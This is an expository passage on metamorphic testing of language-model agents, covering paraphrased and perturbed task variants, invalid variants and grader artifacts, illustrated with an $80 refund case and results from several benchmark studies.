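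In their survey of 93 studies, *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call such a rule a metamorphic relation, a property that must hold between several inputs and their outputs if the program is correct. The tester picks a source input, transforms it into a follow-up input, runs the program on both and checks whether the relation holds. A violation indicates a fault, but a program can satisfy the relation and still be wrong, for instance by giving the same incorrect distance in both directions.

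Wrong answers of this kind are common in language models. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) ran about 561,000 metamorphic tests on three models. In about 27% of the tests, the relation held although the model's answer to the original input was wrong. A tester who has an answer key should therefore use it. In the refund case, the key is a single $80 refund, and the tester can use the relation to derive the key for a variant. The tester can then grade every run against its own correct outcome instead of only comparing two runs.

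Cho and colleagues searched the literature from 1998 onward and found no study of metamorphic testing for language software that met their criteria before 2018. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) built a general testing method called CheckList around it. An invariance test in CheckList changes something that should not affect the result. When the researchers swapped place names in messages to airlines, Google's commercial tool for detecting positive or negative sentiment changed its rating in 20.8% of cases. A directional test changes something that should affect the result in a known way, such as adding "You are lame." to a message, which should not make it count as more positive. Same-outcome and changed-outcome variants apply these two ideas to agents. CheckList also includes simple cases written from scratch to test one ability at a time. In a user study, people with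 CheckList wrote about twice as many tests as people without it and found almost three times as many bugs.

*From Untestable to Testable* (2026) points out that a tester has to define a relation only once and can then apply it to many inputs. For example, the refund team could use the relation "rewording a request does not change the refund" to create one or more variants of each of its forty test cases.

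### Why testers compare end states

A sentiment tool returns a label, but an agent changes its environment. Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, a benchmark whose agents schedule meetings, book travel and serve customers, adapted metamorphic relations to this. Gupta defines an action metamorphic relation as a pair (φ, ψ), in which φ is a change to the task description and ψ is the expected relation between the end states. For most of the changes in the benchmark, such as synonyms or a different order of instructions, the end state should stay the same. Gupta writes this as

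v(S_f, S₀) = v(S′_f, S₀),

where S₀ is the starting state, S_f and S′_f are the end states of the original and the changed run, and v is 1 if the run reached the goal and 0 if it did not. Taken literally, the equation also holds when both runs fail, so a tester should require v = 1 for the variant itself.

In one of Gupta's tasks, the agent has to book the cheapest flight from London to Paris on January 5 for a passenger named Bob. The database contains one flight at $500 and one at $300. The grader checks whether Bob has a confirmed reservation on the $300 flight, and the same check works however the tester words the request.

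Comparing the agent's replies would be much less reliable, because two correct replies rarely use the same words and a reply may not match what the agent did. Comparing sequences of actions would penalize an agent for using a different valid method, such as finding an order by the customer's email address instead of the order number.

When the agent should wait, the end state alone is not enough to tell whether it acted correctly. If a customer leaves out her order number, the agent should ask for it and leave the database unchanged, but the database would also be unchanged if the agent had crashed. One solution is to have the simulated customer supply the number when asked, so the run can continue to the $80 refund. An agent that never asks will then leave the database in a different state from one that does, unless it guesses the number.

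Gupta's φ changes only the task description, and the benchmark introduces tool failures separately. Someone testing a refund agent also needs to change database facts and tool behavior, so the definition has to cover those changes too.

### Variants of the refund case

The table lists five variants of the $80 refund case.

| Variant | What the tester changes | Correct outcome | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
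| Reworded request | The wording of the customer's message | One $80 refund to the original card | Same-outcome |
| Order number missing | The customer gives the number only when asked, and the agent has no other way to identify the order | The agent asks for the number, then issues one $80 refund | Missing-information |
| Delivery exactly 30 days ago | The delivery date, wherever it appears | One $80 refund to the original card | Same-outcome |
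| Delivery 31 days ago | The delivery date, wherever it appears | No refund, and the agent explains that the 30-day limit has passed | Changed-outcome |
| Refund tool times out after paying | The tool sends the $80 but returns an error | The agent checks the payment record before retrying, and the customer receives exactly one $80 refund | Same-outcome |

The tester needs both delivery variants because each catches an error that the other misses. The 31-day variant catches an agent that refunds everything, and the 30-day variant catches one that refuses any old order. Both are valid only if the policy makes clear how to count the days. If two staff members could reasonably disagree about whether an order delivered on March 1 is still eligible on March 31, the tester has to clarify the policy or drop the variants.

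In tests like *τ-bench*, a language model plays the customer, so the wording of a request changes even between runs of the same case. To test a particular rewording, the tester has to fix the customer's opening message in both the base case and the variant.

Which variants to use also depends on how the agent may have overfitted to its test cases. If a developer wrote keyword rules into the scaffold, the tester can expose them with a request that avoids the keyword or mentions it only in passing, like the earlier one with the broken kettle. If the model was trained on synthetic customers who always gave the delivery date in their first message, the tester can have the customer leave it out.

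Rewording a case is a weak test of memorization, because an agent that has memorized "$80 to the card" passes every reworded variant. Cho and colleagues noticed that their models sometimes answered suspiciously well even when the input was badly garbled, and they thought the models had probably been trained on the test data. A tester can detect memorization by changing the case so that the correct outcome changes, for instance by lowering the price or moving the delivery to 31 days ago.

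A changed price can also show whether the agent copies an answer it finds during the run. If the leftover "refunded $80 to card" ticket is still in the database, the tester changes the price to $60 everywhere except in the ticket. A refund of $80 would then suggest that the agent relied on the ticket.

Variants reveal much less when a developer tried many prompts and kept the one that happened to suit the test cases. That prompt may suit reworded versions of the cases equally well, so the tester needs new cases. If a coding agent has built only what its tests check, the tester has to vary how a request arrives.

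### Producing and checking variants

The tester begins with base cases that the agent usually solves, because success cannot drop on a case that it always fails. She should choose these cases from one set of runs and measure base success in another. Suppose an agent succeeds 60% of the time on every case, however the customer words it. If the tester keeps only the cases that it solved in a single run and counts that run as the base result, base success is necessarily 100%. Success on the variants is still 60%, so the apparent drop of 40 points comes entirely from the selection.

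She then writes or generates the change and updates the expected outcome, which can be harder than making the change. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026) used a language model to propose variants for 332 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of work on a desktop computer. All 332 tasks allowed a different starting state, but only 93 allowed changes to the details of the request. The main obstacle was the grader, which for 161 of the other 239 tasks compared the agent's work with a reference file that the researchers could not regenerate for the changed request. A refund team can avoid this by having the grader calculate the correct refund from the order record and the policy instead of storing a fixed amount, such as $80, for each case.

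Next, a second model and a person should check the variant. How much the person adds depends on how complex the case is. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), people reviewed about 1,250 pairs of original and paraphrased questions that an automatic process had accepted as equivalent, and they agreed with it more than 92% of the time on each of the four question sets. Complete agent tasks are harder to check because the request, the policy, the database and the expected outcome all have to fit together. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), which tests customer-service agents with emotional customers, reviewed all 580 of its generated tasks by hand and corrected 101 of them (17%).

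The reviewer needs a precise question. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) proposed having people rate from 1 to 5 whether a change had preserved the meaning, and accepting the change if the average reached a set threshold. Such ratings are too coarse for testing a refund policy, because "I haven't opened it" and "I've hardly used it" are similar in meaning, but only the first customer is entitled to a refund. A safer method is to give the reviewer the request, the records and the policy without the expected outcome, and ask what should happen. If the reviewer's answer differs from the tester's, one of them has made a mistake or the variant is ambiguous.

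The tester also has to confirm that a solution exists. A program can replay a correct sequence of tool calls and check that it produces the expected end state, as *τ-Emotion-Bench* did. This shows that the tools work, but not that an agent could discover what to do. If the customer in the missing-number variant never reveals the number, a replay will still succeed because the number is already written into the sequence. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) adds a verifier agent, which attempts the task with a few incomplete hints in no particular order. For *τ-Emotion-Bench*, a person completed selected tasks that every tested model had failed in all its attempts. Such tasks are good ones to check by hand because models would also fail every attempt at an impossible task.

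If a variant fails any check, the tester either rejects it or repairs it and repeats all the checks, because a repair can introduce a new error. In *AgentPerturb*, for example, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) discard and regenerate any variant that changes more than one thing, alters the goal, has no solution or does not run. The procedure in *A Matter of TASTE* tries progressively simpler changes and, if none passes, uses the unaltered task. The tester should record how many variants of each kind she rejected, because if the checking model tends to reject unusual wording, the remaining variants will be easier than real customers' requests.

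### Writing, templates, rules and language models

A tester can write variants by hand, fill in templates, apply edits with a program or ask a language model to generate them.

| Method | Cost | Coverage | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing by hand | High for every variant | Few variants, but they can target rare situations | Cases that the writer did not think of |
| Templates | Some work at the start, then very little | Many combinations of names, items and dates in similar sentences | Combinations that make no sense |
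| Rule-based edits | Programming for each kind of edit, then very little | Every suitable base case, but only simple changes | Synonyms or typos that alter the meaning |
| Generation by a language model | Low for each variant, plus the cost of checking | The widest range of wording and situations | Fluent text with a fact added, lost or changed |

Ribeiro and colleagues found that writing tests from scratch takes a lot of creativity and effort, and that the tests often cover little. They reduce the work with templates, which are sentences with gaps that are filled from lists. Someone testing a refund agent might use "I'd like to return the {item} I ordered on {date}". Ten items and twenty dates would give 200 requests, but an agent that handles one of these will probably handle most of them.

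Rule-based edits work well for exact values such as dates and prices, but are less dependable with language. *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code* (2025) reports a manual check of a sample of 381 altered programming tasks. One set of editing rules generally preserved the meaning, but another, which replaced words with synonyms and changed individual characters, sometimes damaged it. *AEON* (2022) reports that 44% of 500 generated test cases for language software were false alarms, meaning that the edit had changed the correct answer although the test assumed it had not. Filtering out unnatural or inconsistent texts reduced the rate.

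Language models produce more natural text, but its quality depends heavily on the kind of change. In *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026), people counted a variant as valid if it read fluently and its correct label had not changed. They found 74.1% of variants valid when a language model removed wording from a text, but only 41.3% when it inserted wording. The automatic check came fairly close to these figures, accepting 80.6% and 37.3%, but it overrated variants made by simple rules. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026), automatic checks rejected 1,200 (21%) of the 5,673 candidates that a model generated from 100 problems. Testers who generate variants with a model can therefore expect to discard many of them.

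Combining these methods makes sense for the refund agent. A program can change the delivery date and price, then recalculate the correct outcome. A language model can reword the requests, and a person who knows the policy can write the edge cases.

### How invalid variants create an apparent drop

If a change alters what the agent should do and the tester does not notice, a correct response counts as a failure. In *LLMORPH*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2026) examined 967 violations by hand and concluded that 62% were real faults in the language models and 38% were false positives. They had sampled three violations from each combination of model, task and relation, however often it failed, so the 62% does not estimate the share of real faults among all the violations. They put the share of false positives at between 0% and 70%, depending on the task and the relation. Earlier studies of language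 software had reported rates from 0% to 57%.

The most common cause of false positives was a faulty change to the input. In one test, a program meant to add a spelling mistake turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into "What is the apitpul of Chile?", which a reader might not understand. Other false positives came from comparing the answers. In question answering, 31% arose because the comparison program treated "unknown" and a similar reply with the same meaning as different answers. A refund grader that compares database states avoids errors in comparing answers, but faulty changes to the input can still cause false positives.

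Rerunning failed tests does not reveal which variants are invalid. Cho and colleagues ran every failed test ten times in total. Of the false positives caused by faulty input changes, 46% failed all ten times, compared with 21% of the real faults. This is probably because a faulty change stays the same in every run, and a model can respond consistently to a request whose meaning has changed.

A short calculation shows how much invalid variants can distort a result. Let f be the share of variants that are invalid, s the agent's success rate on the valid ones and g the rate at which the grader passes it on the invalid ones. The measured success rate is

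(1 − f) × s + f × g.

If the agent does equally well on the base cases and the valid variants, the true drop is zero, but the apparent drop is

s − [(1 − f) × s + f × g] = f × (s − g).

Suppose the refund agent succeeds on 90% of base cases and 90% of valid variants. If 15% of the variants are invalid and the grader passes the agent on only 10% of those, its success rate appears to drop by 0.15 × (0.90 − 0.10), or 12 percentage points, on the variants.

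With 200 variants, the agent would fail 17 of the 170 valid ones and 27 of the 30 invalid ones. The invalid variants make up only 15% of the total but account for 61% of the 44 failures. The share of variants that are invalid may therefore be much smaller than the false-positive rate among failures, such as the 38% that Cho and colleagues found.

The tester can correct the figure by removing all 30 invalid variants, which brings the success rate back to 153 out of 170, or 90%. This kind of correction is established. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) describes a rate for attacks on text classifiers that is adjusted for whether people think the altered sentences kept their meaning. But a tester who has seen the results may look harder for faults in the variants the agent failed, so it is better to decide which variants are valid before the run.

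An invalid variant can also hide overfitting. Suppose the tester changes the delivery date to 31 days ago but forgets to change the expected outcome from an $80 refund. An agent that has memorized "$80 to the card" passes, while an agent that reads the date and correctly refuses the refund fails. A reviewer who looks only at failed runs would notice the mistake when the careful agent is tested but miss it when the overfitted agent is.

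## Rewording the task

Customers phrase the same request in many ways, so rewording is usually the first variant testers try. If the refund agent succeeds on the original wording and fails on a paraphrase, it may have overfitted to that wording, or it may be brittle. Either conclusion requires that the paraphrase has the same meaning as the original.

### Paraphrases that keep the task the same

Suppose the $80 order is a blender and the customer writes: "I would like a refund for the blender. It arrived 12 days ago and I have not opened the box. Please refund the card I paid with." A tester can replace words, rearrange the sentences, change the register (how formal the message is), translate the message, or turn a formal ticket into a short chat message. Testers typically make a different mistake with each method.

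| Method | A paraphrase that keeps the task | A careless paraphrase | What the careless version changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | "Please give me my money back for the blender…" | "I would like to return the blender…" | She might want an exchange or store credit |
| Sentence structure | "The blender that arrived 12 days ago is still in its unopened box…" | "I ordered the blender 12 days ago…" | The 12 days now run from the order, not the delivery |
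| Register | "hi can i get a refund for the blender pls, came 12 days ago, box still sealed, same card i paid with" | "is it too late to get a refund for the blender? came 12 days ago, box still sealed" | The agent could correctly answer the question without paying anything |
| Translation | A Spanish message that asks for a "reembolso" (money paid back) | A Spanish message that asks for a "devolución" | The word can mean a refund or the return of goods |
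| Ticket to chat | A short message that covers every field of the ticket | "hey can i get a refund for the blender" | The agent no longer knows whether the box is unopened |

Changing "refund" to "return" makes the request ambiguous, and a reviewer could easily miss this. An agent that asks whether the customer wants her money back or a new blender has done nothing wrong. The run may still end with the $80 refund if the simulated customer can answer, but if she can only repeat her opening message, the agent fails because of the tester's mistake.

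Besides the general validity checks, it helps to list the facts in the original message before rewording it. In this example, they are the action requested, the item, its condition, the delivery date and the payment method. Someone who sees only the paraphrase should be able to produce the same list, with nothing missing or added. Results for translations should be reported separately, because an agent that fails in Spanish may have poor Spanish rather than be sensitive to wording.

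Turning a ticket into a chat message carries the greatest risk of losing information. Coding benchmarks raise the same problem, because an agent typically receives a detailed bug report, while a programmer might type only a sentence or two. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) describes an experiment in which a coding agent worked from the 500 bug reports in SWE-bench Verified, given either the full report, a summary that hid specific details, or the summary plus the chance to question a simulated user who had the full report. The experiment used the summaries to study missing detail, not wording. A lower success rate on shortened bug reports doesn't show that an agent is sensitive to phrasing unless the short versions keep everything the fix requires.

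A tester can separate the two effects by writing two short versions of the same ticket, one that keeps every fact and one that leaves some out. The difference in the agent's results between the original ticket and the complete short version measures the effect of wording, and the difference between the two short versions measures the effect of the missing facts. The effect of missing facts can be very large. In *AM-Bench* (2026), leaving out the goal of a task or making it vague lowered the completion rate by an average of 57.2 percentage points.

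### Three robustness ratios from Princeton

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) at Princeton University compared the effect of rewording with the effects of two other changes. They tested 15 models, released by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. From *τ-bench* they used 26 of the 50 airline tasks, because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. From GAIA they used the 165 validation questions, which an assistant has to answer by browsing the web, reading files or running code, often in many steps.

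They ran each original task five times and had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of it. They defined four strengths of rewording. The mild setting swaps in synonyms and changes the formality, the medium one reorders information, and the strong one rewrites the request as conversation. The main results come from the fourth setting, "naturalistic", which imitates how people type, with typos, abbreviations, missing capitals and sentence fragments. For benchmarks with a simulated customer, they also told the customer to keep the chosen style in later messages.

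The rewording ratio is

R = min(A₁ / A₀, 1),

where A₀ is the success rate on the original tasks and A₁ is the success rate on the paraphrases. The other two ratios have the same form, with A₁ measured after a change to the environment or with faults in the tools.

| Ratio | What the researchers changed | Result on *τ-bench* | Result on GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | The wording of the instructions | Little loss for most frontier models | Pronounced losses for several models |
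| Environment | Names, date formats and the layout of data and tools | Close to 1 for most models | High for most models |
| Faults | Simulated timeouts, server errors and similar failures | Close to 1 for most models | High for most models |

The same ratio can correspond to different drops in percentage points. A ratio of 0.9 describes both a fall from 90% to 81%, which is nine points, and a fall from 30% to 27%, which is three. The drop equals A₀ × (1 − R).

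Capping the ratio at 1 hides any improvement, so chance can only make an agent look worse. Suppose an agent succeeds on 70% of runs whatever the wording, and the researchers make 130 independent runs in each condition, five for each of the 26 *τ-bench* tasks. The agent's measured ratio would average about 0.97 instead of 1. The real bias is probably smaller because runs of the same task tend to end the same way. Even so, a ratio slightly below 1 is not evidence that rewording hurt performance.

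Rabanser and colleagues consider it counterintuitive that models cope with technical failures but stumble over superficial changes of wording. Part of the explanation may be that the faults were mild. Their software injected a fault into 20% of tool calls, then allowed up to three recovery attempts with success probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. In the published pseudocode, the software makes these attempts itself, and the agent sees an error only if all three fail. That happens in

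0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021,

or 2.1%, of calls. An agent that makes ten calls would have an 81% chance of completing the run without seeing a single fault. A fault ratio close to 1 is therefore weak evidence that an agent handles faults well.

Most of the environment changes were to format. On *τ-bench*, "flight_number" became "flightNumber" and 14:00 became 2:00 PM. On GAIA, the researchers also altered the question itself, for example by putting a question about the population of Paris in lowercase and adding "Please" and "Thank you". Success stayed high under these changes, so lowercase letters and politeness alone probably don't explain why rewording lowered success on GAIA.

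### Why rewording cost more on open-ended tasks

Rabanser and colleagues attribute the difference between the benchmarks to how tightly the environment restricts the agent. An airline agent has few tools, and only a few sequences of calls make sense, so it is likely to choose one of them even if it slightly misreads a reworded request. On GAIA, an agent that reads a question a little differently may choose another search strategy, open other pages and compound the misunderstanding at each step. By this account, the refund agent should tolerate rewording better than a research assistant built on the same model.

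The explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it, and the two benchmarks differ in other ways. A *τ-bench* agent can ask the simulated customer to clarify, while a GAIA agent has only the question. The simulated customer's wording also varies from run to run in the original tasks, so the *τ-bench* ratio compares one range of phrasings with another. The GAIA ratio compares new phrasings with a single fixed one.

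Faulty paraphrases may also contribute. The published protocol removes leftover formatting and very short outputs but describes no check that the remaining paraphrases keep the original meaning. One sample GAIA question is about the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A paraphrase of it names Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify the city. In a sample from the strong setting, a passenger's "3 checked bags" become three bags that she will have with her, which could change the baggage fee. Such errors can raise or lower the measured success rate. They probably matter more on GAIA, where the answer may depend on every qualification in the question and the agent cannot ask for clarification.

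### Which changes of wording cause failures

The naturalistic paraphrases combine many kinds of change, so the Princeton results don't show which kinds are harmful. *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (Kim, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested the kinds of change separately in ALFWorld, the simulated household used in several agent studies. ALFWorld's instructions follow fixed templates, such as "put a book in sidetable". The study reworded the action in nine ways and the objects in two. It applied each change alone and in every pairing of an action change with an object change, which gives 9 + 2 + 9 × 2 = 29 types of paraphrase. Applying these to 226 instructions produced 6,554 variants.

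The tests covered five general-purpose models of 7 to 24 billion parameters, guided only by a prompt, and small models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters trained with reinforcement learning on ALFWorld. Four training algorithms produced the latter group. The declines ranged from 21% to 52% of the original success rate.

| Model | Trained on ALFWorld | Success on original wording | Success on paraphrases | Drop in points | Relative decline |
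|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-3, 24B | No | 80.7% | 63.8% | 16.9 | 20.9% |
| Qwen3, 14B | No | 82.1% | 60.1% | 22.0 | 26.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B, with GiGPO | Yes | 95.8% | 61.8% | 34.0 | 35.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B, with PPO | Yes | 86.0% | 49.8% | 36.2 | 42.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B, with GRPO | Yes | 75.8% | 50.9% | 24.9 | 32.8% |

The GiGPO agent scored 13.7 points higher than the untrained 14-billion-parameter model on the original wording, but only 1.7 points higher on the paraphrases. The PPO agent beat the GRPO agent by 10.2 points on the original wording but scored slightly lower than it on the paraphrases, so someone choosing between the two algorithms from the original scores could have picked the wrong one.

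Synonyms for objects caused most of the drop in performance. The trained agents still did well when an instruction said "hardcover book" instead of "book", and with seven of the nine rewordings of the action. But when "novel" replaced "book", the trained 7-billion-parameter agents typically succeeded less than 20% of the time. The untrained models' performance dropped less, and the drops were spread more evenly across the types of paraphrase.

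Kim and colleagues then checked whether training had made the models forget what the synonyms meant. Given a complete list of ALFWorld's object names, the 7-billion-parameter models matched a synonym to the right name nearly 80% of the time, compared with 1.2% by chance, and training made almost no difference. During the task, however, trained agents with the right object in view took it in more than 90% of cases when the instruction used the object's original name, but in only 20% to 56% when the instruction used a synonym. An agent that sees a book while looking for a novel has to decide whether to take the book or keep searching for something labeled "novel".

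The researchers tested this diagnosis by adding a program that replaces the customer's word with the closest object name the agent has seen so far. With the model unchanged, the GiGPO agent's success rate on the paraphrases rose from 61.8% to 77.4%. The trained agents' dependence on exact names fits the definition of overfitting, because the training and test instructions share the same templates and labels. But the untrained models also lost 21% to 46% of their original success, so part of the decline in both groups may come from a general sensitivity to wording rather than overfitting.

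The overall figures depend on the mix of paraphrases. Ten of the 29 types replace an object's name, and a set with fewer of them would have produced a smaller drop. Six types, including two of those ten, turn the instruction into a question, such as "is the book in the sidetable yet?", or a hint, such as "the sidetable is currently missing a book". These caused the largest losses among the changes to the action, although a person might reasonably answer the question instead of moving the book. The averages therefore poorly predict how real users' phrasing would affect performance, and the results for each type are more useful.

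In the equivalent test for the refund agent, a customer calls the blender a "smoothie maker" when the order record lists a "countertop blender". The agent has to look up her orders and recognize the item. Rephrasing only "I would like a refund" would not test this.

### Rewording single questions

Studies of single questions can cover many more cases than agent studies. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models, all from 2024 or earlier, on nearly 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks. Each question appeared in its original wording and in five paraphrases written by GPT-4o mini, with the answer options and their order unchanged. On average, a model gave different answers to different wordings of the same question for 15% to 30% of the questions in each benchmark.

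To measure the effect on accuracy, the researchers drew 1,000 random mixtures of original and paraphrased questions for each benchmark. On MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, 28 of the 34 models had a score on the original wording that was above the middle half of their scores on these mixtures, five were within that range, and one was below it. These counts don't measure how much higher the original scores were, because an original score can lie just above the range. The ranking of the models hardly changed, with a rank correlation above 0.9 on every benchmark.

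Lunardi and colleagues did not check all the paraphrases by hand. They point out that accuracy averaged 54% on both the first and the fifth paraphrase, but two paraphrases can be equally hard and still both differ in meaning from the original. One especially risky instruction was for the paraphrasing model to complete sentence fragments "in a natural way". In HellaSwag, one of the six benchmarks, the tested model must choose the right continuation of an unfinished passage, and the correct option may no longer fit once the passage has been completed.

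*MANAGERBENCH* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025), a safety benchmark, provides contrary evidence. It gives models the role of a manager who has to choose between an option that achieves a business goal but harms people and a safe option that performs worse. A control set has the same structure, except that the harm is only to objects such as furniture. The researchers paraphrased the business goal and compared two scores for each of four models. Gemini 2.5 Pro avoided harm about five points more often after the rewording, while the other seven scores changed by about one point or less.

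These results are reassuring about the benchmark but are weak evidence about agents in general. Simhi and colleagues changed only the goal in a long scenario and kept the same two options. The models had no tools to call and no object to find, so a slight misreading could not lead them into a long series of wrong steps. Averages can also stay stable while individual answers change, if the changes cancel out.

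### Sensitivity created by the grader

The grader can also cause a score to drop after rewording. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that this effect accounts for much of the sensitivity to wording reported in earlier work. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. The templates varied the wording of the instructions, the option labels and the way the answer was requested, but kept the questions the same.

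The researchers compared simple automatic grading with grading by another language model that judged whether the answer was correct in meaning. For multiple-choice questions, the automatic method compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the options instead of reading a written answer. Under this method, Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template. The standard deviation across templates was 28 percentage points, compared with half a point when a language model did the grading. Grading with a language model also raised the average correlation between the rankings of four open models under different templates from 0.30 to 0.92.

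Graders that rejected correct answers in an unexpected form made rankings less stable, but a language-model grader isn't the only solution. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, Hua and colleagues used a program that recognizes equivalent expressions, and it produced rankings about as stable as those from the language-model grader.

Some sensitivity to wording remained even when people graded the answers. They checked answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the answers were all correct or all incorrect, while for the other 27%, the result depended on the template. On the difficult science questions of GPQA, that share was 48%. An agent's average can therefore stay the same while individual customers get different results depending on how they write.

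The argument applies only in part to the other studies. Lunardi and colleagues also took the option with the highest probability, but they changed only the question and kept the answer format fixed, so format problems should affect both versions about equally. The failures in ALFWorld included leaving a visible object untouched, which misreading a written answer can't explain. GAIA is more exposed to format problems because its grader requires an exact match with a short answer, apart from some allowance for formatting. If a paraphrase leads an agent to write "about 2.1 million" instead of the expected figure, a correct search can count as a failure. Exact matching may therefore account for some of the difference between GAIA and *τ-bench*.

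A grader that compares database states avoids most of this problem, because it doesn't check what the agent writes. But many customer-service tests also check what the agent told the customer, and an informal request may lead to an informal reply. If the refund grader searches the reply for "$80.00", it will fail an agent that refunds the correct amount but writes "80 bucks". Recording the database and message results separately would show whether the rewording changed what the agent did or only how it described it.

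## Missing, wrong and irrelevant information

A paraphrase keeps the facts of a request, but real customers also leave facts out, get them wrong or bury them in irrelevant detail. An agent can score well on a fixed test set without being able to handle any of this, because test cases usually include all the information needed to resolve them. In the refund team's forty cases, every customer gives a valid order number, so an agent that never asks for one loses no points. A developer who tunes the agent on those cases might even tell it not to ask questions, since that shortens the runs and leaves the score unchanged.

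An agent can also succeed by guessing. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, point out that a grader that checks only the result scores a lucky guess the same as a careful question. Lucky guesses can be very common. *EgoUseBench* (2026) has 28 tasks in which an agent must select an item on a website and may need to ask which one the user means. Four models completed 112 scored runs and selected the right item in 78. In 69 of those 78, at least two items still fitted the request when the agent chose. Only three of the 78 included an answer from the user that settled which item they meant.

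### Twelve ways to change what an agent knows

Xu and colleagues built AgentPerturb to test such problems systematically. It changes one of four sources of information: the user's request, the procedure for doing the work, the context from earlier conversations, or the tool descriptions. Each change removes something the agent needs, adds something irrelevant or makes something incorrect, which gives 12 kinds of variant. The refund examples in the table are added here for illustration.

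| Source | Missing | Redundant | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| User request | No order number | A long story about the customer's new kitchen | A misspelled product name |
| Procedure | No mention of checking the delivery date | An unrelated policy on gift wrapping | A wrong name for the refund tool |
| Earlier context | A summary of yesterday's chat that omits the item | A chat about another order, already settled | A summary that misspells the customer's name |
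| Tool description | No mention of a required field | Several extra tools that seem to do the same job | A false claim that the lookup tool covers only the past week |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro first reads a task and picks a source and a type of change that suit it. A language model then rewrites that source, guided by examples and a list of permitted edits. It must keep the original author's voice and avoid words such as "fake" or "trap" that would give the change away. To make a request redundant, for instance, it may add at least 300 words of plausible background. If the change removes something necessary, the researchers attach a note for a simulated user, who supplies the fact when the agent asks. A separate model then applies the four checks described earlier.

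The instructions for the incorrect variants specify realistic slips in spelling, naming or configuration that leave the true answer intact. Most of these variants therefore test whether an agent tolerates a slip, not whether it rejects a false fact. One published example goes further and changes the destination of a software edit from the "main" branch to the "release" branch. An agent given only the altered request would be right to follow it, so a tester who copies this example should make sure that another source still names the correct branch.

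### Results from ten models

The experiment tested ten models on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks. APEX-Agents has tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and its grader gives partial credit. Toolathlon has long tasks that involve several applications, and its grader gives only a pass or a fail. Each model ran every original task once and each of its twelve variants once, so each model made 300 variant runs per benchmark. All the models used the same scaffold, Codex CLI.

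The average score fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on APEX-Agents, a relative loss of 21.8%, and from 25.0 to 18.4 on Toolathlon, a relative loss of 26.4%. In percentage points, the drop was larger on APEX-Agents (15.3) than on Toolathlon (6.6). The 26.4% is calculated from the average scores. Averaging the relative losses of the ten models on Toolathlon gives about 30%.

| Model | APEX-Agents, original | APEX-Agents, variants | Relative loss | Toolathlon, original | Toolathlon, variants | Relative loss |
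|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.5 | 80.6 | 5.7% | 34.0 | 29.7 | 12.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 | 80.3 | 4.4% | 32.0 | 24.1 | 24.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 | 47.0 | 46.6% | 28.0 | 21.4 | 23.6% |
| Hunyuan-3-High | 64.0 | 54.1 | 15.5% | 16.0 | 8.3 | 48.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 64.0 | 36.4 | 43.1% | 12.0 | 7.1 | 40.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 72.0 | 52.3 | 27.4% | 16.0 | 7.1 | 55.6% |

Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max had the same original score on APEX-Agents, but Qwen3.8-Max lost almost three times as much. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest original score of the ten models but lost 41 points, so someone who chose a model by its original score would have picked one of the most fragile.

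The figures for single models are imprecise because each original score comes from 25 runs. If a model passes 64% of pass-or-fail tasks, its score over 25 runs has a standard deviation of 9.6 points, though partial credit reduces this somewhat. On Toolathlon, GLM-5.2's original score of 16 represents four successes. With two successes, its loss would have been about 11% instead of 55.6%.

The most harmful changes differed between the two benchmarks, judging by the five models with detailed results on both. On APEX-Agents, the procedure was the most harmful of the four sources to change and redundant information was the most harmful type of change, but several combinations of source and type were almost equally harmful. On Toolathlon, removing information from the user's request did far more harm than anything else. A refund team therefore can't assume that the most harmful change in another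 domain will be the most harmful in its own.

Xu and colleagues also conclude that sensitivity depends more on which source changes than on how it changes, but their evidence is weak. The losses caused by two kinds of variant correlated at 0.45 on average when both changed the same source and at 0.37 when both made the same type of change. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.00 to 0.15.

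### False tool descriptions and unnoticed errors

A false tool description can do more damage than a missing tool. In one variant, the description of a tool that reads text files falsely said it could read only certain file types. Across 19 variants with a rewritten description, Hunyuan-3-High's success fell by 21.1 percentage points, compared with 5.3 points when a tool was missing and 4.3 when a nonexistent tool was added. Xu and colleagues explain that a falsely described tool still works and returns no error, so nothing alerts the agent. The explanation is reasonable, but the 21.1-point drop is a net loss of only four successes, and each of the other two drops is a net loss of one.

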